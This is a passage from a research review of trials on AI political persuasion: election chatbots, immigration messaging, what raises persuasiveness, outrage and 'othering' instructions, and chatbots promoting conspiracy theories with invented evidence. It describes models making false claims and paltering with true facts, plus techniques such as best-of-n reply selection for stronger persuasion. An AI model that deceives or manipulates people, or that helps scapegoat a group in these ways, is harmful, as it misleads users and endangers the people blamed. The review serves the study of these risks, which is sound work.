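The first randomised trials of AI persuasion used static text. Goldstein and colleagues (2024) studied AI-written propaganda, and Bai and colleagues (2025) studied AI-written messages about policy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that both teams used models based on GPT-3, an early system long since surpassed. Most of the recent trials test conversations, in which the model can answer a person's objections.

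### Elections in three countries

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, reports experiments during three national elections. In the US experiment, which ran from August to November 2024, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random, and rated their preference again. They knew they were talking to an AI.

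A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The effects were much larger in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), where chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts ranged from roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group of voters.

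Waldron puts the 3.9 points at about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. That comparison is rough because the advertisements had different viewers and test conditions.

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The Dutch experiment on the job market may show a similar effect, since an accusation changed people's ratings of the distant EU more than those of their own government. If this holds for blame in general, a chatbot would have the most influence when people know little about the accused. Tenants, for example, might know little about a foreign investor or about newcomers they have never met.

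Vargiu and Nai (2025), who refereed the paper by Lin and colleagues, call its effects striking in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. But in their reviews they criticised its single scale from Harris to Trump, because a move from 80 to 76 could mean that someone had come to like Harris more or Trump less. Another referee considered the immediate effect on opinion clear, but objected that Lin and colleagues had interpreted dozens of results without correcting for the number of tests, so chance may explain some of the minor ones.

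A companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Vargiu and Nai report that a model optimised for persuasion in every way the researchers could think of moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. This model also made more false claims. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power.

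### Immigration, schools and tailored messages

Elections are only loosely related to blaming a group. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came closer with an experiment on immigration, which they ran in May 2024 with 1,862 Americans. Participants said whether the country should admit more immigrants, spend more on border security and make it easier for businesses to sponsor visas. A second experiment asked 1,819 people about teachers who bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 then argued against each person's position in one of four ways:

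- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's age, religion, income, party and other answers
- a six-turn conversation in which it gave reasons to change position
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no arguments of its own and asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves

A control group read or chatted about board games.

The motivational interview had no clear effect on views of immigration. Every other treatment moved opinions in both experiments, mostly by 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. People also became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for.

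Neither tailored messages nor conversations did better than generic messages, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. Lin and colleagues found much the same in Poland, where a chatbot that hardly adapted its arguments to the person was about as persuasive as one that did. The landlords' association in the invented town might therefore gain little by tailoring its message to forty kinds of tenant. Argyle and colleagues caution that they tested only one kind of tailoring, and that more intimate knowledge of a person might be more useful.

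Most of the persuasive messages in the immigration experiment argued for immigration. Of the roughly 1,270 people who received one, only about 340 began with pro-immigration views and were given arguments against immigration. Nearly 600 began with restrictive views and were given arguments for it. The other 340 were neutral, and a programming error sent all of them pro-immigration arguments. The average effect of 2.5 to 4 points therefore reflects how well GPT-4 defended immigration more than how well it attacked it.

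The researchers also asked whether participants found their political opponents reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, the messages moved participants closer to their opponents' policies without clearly increasing respect for those opponents. On schools, respect rose only after conversations, perhaps because GPT-4 often used tolerance as an argument. An AI can evidently change people's views of a policy without changing their views of the people involved, though these questions were about political opponents rather than immigrants.

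### Arguing for and against a benefit for immigrants

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on a more specific policy: letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. They also tested arguments about raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Across the two experiments, they recruited 19,145 participants through the survey platform Prolific.

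Study 1, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. On immigration, some watched a 43-second video of a human advocate arguing for the lower fees, some discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for them, and some watched an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the conversations increased the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advocate's video increased it by 13.5. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

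The experiment compares two products that a campaign could buy, a chatbot and a video. The chatbot moved a larger share of the people it reached, but it also took far more of their time, so the result doesn't prove that the AI wrote better arguments. In the median conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, and participants could spend more than eight minutes with it, over ten times the length of the video. A human who chatted with them for eight minutes might have done as well.

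The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because the human video failed to load. Chatbots that argued against the increase moved opinion by 13.6 points. For the video's effect, Chen and colleagues used an estimate of 9.7 points from an earlier study, which fell to 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

These effects look far larger than those in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, partly because the units differ. Chen and colleagues counted how many people switched between supporting a policy and not supporting it. On their original five-point scale, the conversations about immigration moved the average answer by 0.569 points. The scale has four steps, so this is about 14 points out of 100, still several times the 2.5 to 4 points that GPT-4 achieved. Better models may explain part of the difference. The choice of question may too, since people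 probably have firmer views on the number of immigrants than on college fees.

Study 2 tried to change people's minds in both directions. In November 2025, 6,157 people first said whether they supported or opposed one of the two policies, without the option of a neutral answer. Those assigned to a chatbot then talked to one that argued against their position. These were the effects on the tuition policy, in percentage points toward the chatbot's side:

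| Model | Arguing for the benefit | Arguing against the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 |

On average, the arguments for the benefit moved 24.6% of its opponents and the arguments against it moved 6.6% of its supporters. Each figure in the right-hand column has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the effects of Gemini and Grok are only just distinguishable from zero.

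The minimum wage results don't fit well with one possible explanation, that language models are better at arguing for left-wing positions. Arguments for the increase moved more people to their side, by an average of 16.5 percentage points compared with 13.5 for arguments against it. But the arguments against it moved the average answer further on the full five-point scale, by 0.64 points compared with 0.43. Immigration was the only issue on which the left-wing arguments clearly did better on both measures.

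Supporters of the tuition policy may have been harder to move. Argyle and colleagues cite research finding that liberals attach more moral conviction to immigration and are less flexible about it. Models may also be worse at arguing against a benefit for immigrants than for one. Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they chose which side to argue to each person based on that person's existing opinion, so the two columns of the table describe different people.

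The weak effect of arguing against the benefit resembles the result of the 15-country experiment, in which an article that blamed immigrants did not persuade readers on average and made them less willing to act. But Study 2 tried to convert only people who already supported a benefit for immigrants, probably the hardest audience for such a message, so the weak effect does not show that AI is bad at turning people against immigrants. A real campaign would also address people who are undecided or already hostile, and the German studies found that propaganda against Jews worked best where people were already prejudiced.

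In Study 1, all the chatbots argued for the position they were given. In Study 2, they did so in every conversation but one, in which Claude discussed both sides. But arguing that a state shouldn't subsidise someone's tuition is ordinary politics, so this doesn't show that the models would write an attack on immigrants if asked.

The two studies also give a rough idea of progress between model generations. Grok 4 appeared in both and was about equally persuasive when arguing for the tuition policy, with effects of 18.8 and 19.1 points. Over the same three months, as newer versions replaced older ones, Claude's effect rose from 22.4 to 31.4 points, Gemini's from 20.9 to 25.2 and GPT's from 19.0 to 22.5. The comparison is only suggestive, because Study 1 included people who already supported the policy and Study 2 did not.

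### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by having humans and AI systems hold the same kind of conversation. Their experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026. People in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions, chatted by text with a persuader and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

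The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, opinions moved by these amounts on a 100-point scale:

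| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |

Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

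For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

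This result helps answer whether AI makes messages more convincing or only cheaper. In a live chat, AI is more convincing because it can supply far more material than a human can type. That advantage may be much smaller in a leaflet or a speech, where the human author has days to write and the audience will tolerate only so many words. There, the low price of AI text is likely to matter more. The experiments also paired strangers, and a friend or a trusted local politician might persuade people in ways that neither the debaters nor the AI could.

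### How much remains after months

Opinions drift back after the conversation ends. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, about 34% of the effect remained after 41 days. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, so about 1.3 points would remain at that rate.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer, asking 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true effect may well be zero. The researchers had not planned this follow-up in advance, but it is the longest so far for conversations with AI.

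The two results suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If two thirds of it disappeared every 41 days, less than a thousandth would remain after ten months, but the British participants kept about a seventh. Differences in models, countries and issues could explain some of this gap. A small lasting effect is also evidence against the idea that participants merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for most of a year.

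Someone who wants to redirect a grievance could achieve a lot with one conversation in the final week before an election, but would achieve little with one long before it. People who use chatbots every day might hear the same accusation many times, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations add to the effect or just renew it.

### Policy opinions, blame and action

In all these trials, the researchers paid people to take part and gave them one side of a dispute. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside an experiment encounter many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them.

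Most of these trials also measured only opinions and intentions, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant opening another website and entering a name and email address. Compared with chats about neutral topics, these conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

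These effects are much larger than the negligible effects on behaviour in the review of 138 framing experiments. A likely reason is that the AI explicitly asked people to sign the petition and they could do so as soon as the conversation ended, whereas a news article usually doesn't ask readers to sign a petition or provide one.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but a strong one is unlikely. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already had.

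If the same pattern holds for grievances, the greatest danger may be that AI gets people to act on views they already hold, rather than changing their minds. An AI that failed to convince a single neutral tenant could still get people who already blamed newcomers to sign a petition against them or come to a meeting. Trials that measure only opinions would miss this. However, none of the petitions attacked a group, and signing one takes very little effort. In the experiments with professional canvassers, an AI also increased donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while the canvassers increased them by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

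None of these trials measured blame. Someone who turns against lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants may have decided that the state can't afford them, without thinking that immigrants caused any problem, and a supporter of the lower fees may still blame immigrants for high rents. A chatbot can also change a person's view of a policy without making them angry.

Before the conversations in Study 2, Chen and colleagues asked participants how favourably they viewed illegal immigrants, but their main outcomes afterwards covered only the two policies. Asking again would have shown whether arguments against the benefit also made people dislike the group. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a paper on persuasion in voice conversations, cites a 2025 preprint by Costello and colleagues titled *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, which suggests that AI can improve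 such feelings. AI might also be able to increase prejudice, but the lopsided results on tuition fees are a reason not to assume that it would do both equally well.

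## Trials comparing evidence, anger and other ways an AI can argue

A group that wants to redirect a town's anger could ask a language model for angrier messages if models persuade mainly by provoking fear and anger, but it would need plausible claims about its target if they persuade mainly by supplying information. Researchers have tested which approach is more persuasive by randomly assigning models different instructions and comparing how far each version moves opinions.

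### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest comparison and the companion study to the election experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models that argued for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

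The trial separated several possible sources of persuasive power. The table shows how many points each one added to the average effect:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, same estimated size | 3.5 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 |
| Picking the most promising reply, open models | 2.3 |
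| Picking the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The figure for computing power is an average over all the models. Among commercial models alone, size made no reliable difference, probably because each developer trains its models differently. The newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), though both are probably much larger.

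Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade in two ways. First, they trained open models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The gain of 0.3 points may be due to chance. Second, they had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and used another model to pick one. They had trained that model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. In the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), this second method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a strong persuader without depending on a commercial developer.

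No method of personalisation added more than one point. The models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. Personalisation also added little in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues.

A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points. A conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more, although Argyle and colleagues had found conversation no more persuasive than a message. A text short enough for a leaflet thus achieved about two thirds of the conversation's effect.

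The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, while the information prompt was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's own views before arguing. The information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views both did worse than the basic instruction. The trial shows that facts were more persuasive than several psychological techniques, but it didn't compare facts with anger, because no instruction was designed specifically to make people angry.

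### More claims, and more false ones

To find out why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o identify every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Across instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the whole trial, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. However, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, so some of the extra persuasion may have come from other effects of the instructions, such as longer or more confident replies.

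A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and a claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the AI's. By this measure, 81% of all claims were accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models received the most persuasive instruction:

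| Model | Accurate with information prompt | Accurate with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, newer version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Other changes showed a similar trade-off. Picking the most promising reply made the open models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitating persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but hardly affected persuasion. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

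In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about 16 were accurate and 7 (30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which about five were accurate and one (16%) was inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large open model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may make false ones because it runs out of true ones.

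If people are equally persuaded by true and false claims, fact-checking offers limited protection against scapegoating. The landlords' association's one-sided message about newcomers would get a perfect accuracy score. David Rand, a senior author on both this study and the election study, said in remarks carried by The Good Men Project that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

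### Politeness and facts in the election experiments

Lin and colleagues looked for 27 persuasion strategies in their American conversations. Opinions shifted more when the AI was polite, used facts and responded to what the person had said, while attempts to stir up anger were not associated with larger shifts. These findings are correlational, and the causation could run the other way, since it is easier to stay polite with somebody who is already being persuaded.

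A bigger problem is that Lin and colleagues had told the models to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". Vargiu and Nai point this out in the *Peer Review File* published with the study, and ask whether it is any surprise that the models were polite and factual. The study must therefore have produced few angry conversations to learn from.

After another referee asked for strategies to be assigned at random, Lin and colleagues added experiments in Canada and Poland in which some models had to argue without facts or evidence. These models mostly told stories, and they changed people's preferences between candidates significantly less. The results for voting intentions were less consistent. Lin and colleagues report in their supplement that a chatbot arguing for the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre increased the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage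 points with facts and by 2.5 without. Removing the facts made no significant difference to voting intentions for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

The instruction to avoid facts also banned "rationality" and "critical thinking", which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The models may therefore have been less persuasive partly because their conversation was worse in general. A fairer comparison would have let the second group of models argue as well as they could in an angry style.

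Politeness in these experiments means politeness toward the participant. A chatbot can be polite to a tenant while blaming newcomers for all the town's problems. The finding that rudeness doesn't help persuade people is therefore weak evidence about whether hostility toward a third party would.

### Where the information prompt failed

Chen and colleagues gave half of their chatbots the same information prompt and told the other half only to persuade. The table shows the effects in percentage points, averaged over arguments about college fees for illegal immigrants and about the minimum wage:

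| Model | Plain instruction | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The prompt gave no advantage overall. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helped Claude and Grok and substantially hurt the GPT models. The harm is much clearer than the benefit, since the gains for Claude and Grok in August were under one point and could easily be due to chance. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, the same instruction was especially effective with two earlier OpenAI models, so a strategy that works with one model may fail with its successor.

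Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate how much 4,790 conversations used each of ten strategies, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each additional point for urging people to do something concrete, such as calling a representative, was associated with 0.38 points more persuasion on the five-point opinion scale. Each additional point for challenging or rebutting the participant was associated with 0.33 points less. Naming sources and citing numbers had practically no association with persuasion. GPT-5 urged action unusually often without the information prompt, which may explain why it was so persuasive in that case. But these too are correlations, and a chatbot has more to rebut when a participant resists and more reason to suggest a next step when the participant agrees.

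### Telling an AI to provoke outrage or malign people

Two trials come closer to testing anger, because they randomly assigned instructions that included outrage or attacks on other people.

The second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, from March 2026, compared eight ways of getting people to sign. One instruction told the AI to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice. Others told it to help people plan exactly when and how they would sign, to lead them through a series of small commitments, or to supply facts about the issue. All eight increased signing. Letting the AI combine every method increased it most, by 23.7 percentage points, and supplying facts increased it least, by 16.2. The outrage instruction increased it by between 16.2 and 20.6 points. With about 1,000 people per instruction, a gap of less than roughly 4 points between two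 instructions could easily be due to chance, so outrage was at best slightly better than facts.

In the first petition experiment, instructing the AI to use facts worked much better than a random mix of other instructions at changing opinions, but no better at getting people to sign. Facts increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random mix. They increased signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the random mix.

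The outrage instruction also mixed anger with empathy, and most of the petitions sought help for people such as disabled children or asylum seekers. Making people feel sorry for a victim may work quite differently from making them furious at a culprit.

The other trial, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told some versions to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt and "othering and maligning", which means casting people as outsiders or speaking ill of them. Other versions had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers barred them from inventing information or deceiving. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments.

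The manipulative version used at least one of the techniques in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Both versions changed beliefs and increased willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The manipulative version had an advantage on some measures when the subject was investments or food supplements. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one domain may not hold in another, and blaming a group for a hardship is a different task from the three tested here.

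This trial only partly tested accusatory messages. Maligning was one of eight manipulative techniques, and about 70% of the manipulative version's replies used none of the eight. A small additional effect of maligning could have gone unnoticed, especially if another technique, such as an appeal to guilt, put people off.

### Whether the anger has to come from the message

These results could mean that an AI that argues politely from evidence is poorly suited to scapegoating. Anger seems to add little to what a model can achieve with claims, and accusations can backfire. In the 15-country experiment, the article blaming immigrants made people less willing to act.

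But the anger doesn't have to come from the AI. A tenant whose rent has doubled is already angry, and a calm list of facts about newcomers could direct that anger at them. In the laboratory, students insulted by one person took it out on another, and German newspapers in 1931 gave readers someone to blame for hardship that a banking crisis had caused. A calm style may even be an advantage, because a message that looks like research gives people a more respectable excuse for hostility than a rant does.

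The second reading fits the evidence better, since none of the trials shows that a message has to be angry to assign blame. But it too goes beyond the evidence, because the trials didn't measure blame or select people for having a grievance. The weak effect of facts on petition signing is another reason for doubt, because an accusation that people accept but don't act on does less harm.

An experiment could separate the two readings by varying the audience's anger and the AI's style independently. Researchers could recruit tenants whose rent has recently risen and have half of them write about the increase, while the others write about something neutral. An AI would then blame newcomers, either with calm claims or with angry accusations that contain few claims, and a control group would chat about another subject. Afterwards, everyone would rate their anger and say how far newcomers, landlords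 and the council were to blame. They would also decide whether to give up some of their own money to deny newcomers a benefit. The two readings predict different results:

| Comparison | If the message must supply the anger | If existing anger is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Calm claims and angry accusations | Angry accusations do more | Calm claims do at least as well |
| Calm claims after writing about rent or a neutral subject | Little difference | Much stronger after writing about rent |

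Another version of the AI could present the same facts about newcomers along with how much landlords and the council contributed to the rent increase. If participants then blamed newcomers much less, the choice of facts would explain the effect better than the AI's skill at arguing.

The second comparison in the table would need a large sample. If 1,000 people are enough to detect the effect of calm claims, researchers would need about 4,000 to detect an equally large difference in that effect between tenants who wrote about their rent and those who did not.

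Ethics is a harder obstacle than cost. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers can't defend causing real harm to the people they study, and an experiment that turns tenants against their neighbours could also harm people who never agreed to take part. Researchers could invent a group or accuse a large company instead. But participants would have no existing prejudice against an invented group, and in the German studies, prejudice that existed long before the propaganda made a large difference.

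## Trials in which AI argues for or against a conspiracy or hostile claim

A conspiracy theory claims that a group secretly worked together to do something, usually something harmful, so anyone who comes to believe it accepts an accusation against that group. Trials on conspiracy theories are therefore a closer test of whether AI can steer blame than trials on college fees or the minimum wage.

### Persuading undecided people

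Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they half believed it. An AI condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random, and the participant rated the sentence again. An AI that checked the theories against the web classified 91% as false and 2% as true.

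The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for whichever side it was on. The table shows how many points belief moved on average:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

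When allowed to lie, the chatbot was about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them, and the standard model did roughly as well as the one without safeguards. However, debunking produced more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory mostly made people somewhat more suspicious, though the 7% moved that far after a conversation that typically lasted about five minutes.

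Participants also liked the chatbot better when it promoted their theory than when it debunked it. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger, said they learned more from it, found it more collaborative and did not think it was more biased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.37 points after debunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting chatbot seemed more collaborative because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so it confirmed their judgement while the debunking chatbot challenged it. A tenant who already half suspects newcomers might respond just as warmly to a chatbot that agrees.

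In an exploratory analysis, belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned in the conversation also rose after the AI promoted a different theory and fell after it debunked one. Persuading people of one accusation might therefore make them more receptive to others.

### Corrections

After the final questions, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have lied to them. A new chatbot with the full transcript then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard model, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99, then dropped to 10 after the correction.

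But the false case may still have had some effect after the correction. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first experiment, about 6 points lower than those who heard the false case and then the correction. With the standard model, the gap was nearly 10 points. The comparison is rough because the correction was meant to rebut particular claims rather than the whole theory.

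The correction also had advantages that few real corrections have. It came immediately, reached everyone, began by admitting the deception and could answer exactly what the first chatbot had written. In the invented town, a tenants' union would not know what the landlords' chatbot had told each tenant, and many tenants would never talk to the union's chatbot. The experiments did not test whether a correction works equally well after weeks or months.

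### Persuading people of falsehoods with true facts

In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot always to use accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, the share of its supporting claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by almost two thirds. The instruction did not noticeably weaken debunking.

Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot made no real attempt to promote the theory, though it was supposed to. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. But the instruction also made the chatbot less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, leaving it with 64% of the standard model's effect.

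The chatbot could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out their context or placing true claims side by side so that they imply something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. For example, a chatbot in the invented town might mention that the council met privately with a charity that houses newcomers, that the charity rented 200 flats the following year and that rents then rose faster than ever. Together these statements suggest a secret deal, but all three could be true without one.

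Even in the first two experiments, where the chatbot was free to lie, its persuasiveness did not depend on lying. Belief in the theory rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, not much less than the overall averages. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not control how accurate each conversation was.

An instruction to be accurate would probably do less to prevent scapegoating than it did to limit the case for conspiracy theories in this experiment. Few true facts support the idea that the Moon landing was faked, whereas the landlords' association in the invented town could blame newcomers using only true figures. A political group also has no reason to give its own chatbot such an instruction, so the AI's developer would have to impose it. Costello and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept rather than a reliable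 safeguard, and they label its results exploratory because they did not preregister it separately.

### Newer models, and what people would post

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories whatever its instructions, and lowered belief by 14.0 points even when it was supposed to raise it. The other three did as they were told:

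| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Claude was at least as good at promoting conspiracy theories as the other two models, though the share of its claims that were false was about half as large as theirs. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the evidence from political persuasion that false claims add little to what true ones achieve.

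Before and after the conversation, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After debunking, the share who would probably publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the share who would probably publish a supportive post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, and each of these increases could be due to chance.

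People therefore came to believe accusations that they were reluctant to repeat. Participants in the Dutch video experiment also showed this reluctance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. A campaign might overcome this reluctance by giving people an excuse like those Bursztyn and colleagues tested, such as a scholarly study to cite, though "a chatbot told me" may be a poor one. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want anyone to spread conspiracy theories.

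### Believing an accusation and dividing blame

These experiments differ from scapegoating in several ways. Many popular conspiracy theories, such as those about the September 11 attacks or the assassination of President Kennedy, accuse the government or another powerful body, which can defend itself better than a small minority can. Some theories involve no grievance, since few people are angry about what the government may be hiding at Area 51, a secret air base in Nevada. The participants also began undecided, whereas Nazi propaganda worked best where people were already prejudiced.

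Most importantly, the experiments measured whether people believed a theory, not how angry they were or whether they wanted to punish anyone. No published trial appears to have asked people, before and after they talked to an AI, how they divide the blame for one harm among several possible culprits. Ratings of a single theory can't replace this measure, because the Dutch newspaper experiment showed that people can blame one party more without blaming the others less.

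### Talking committed believers out of a theory

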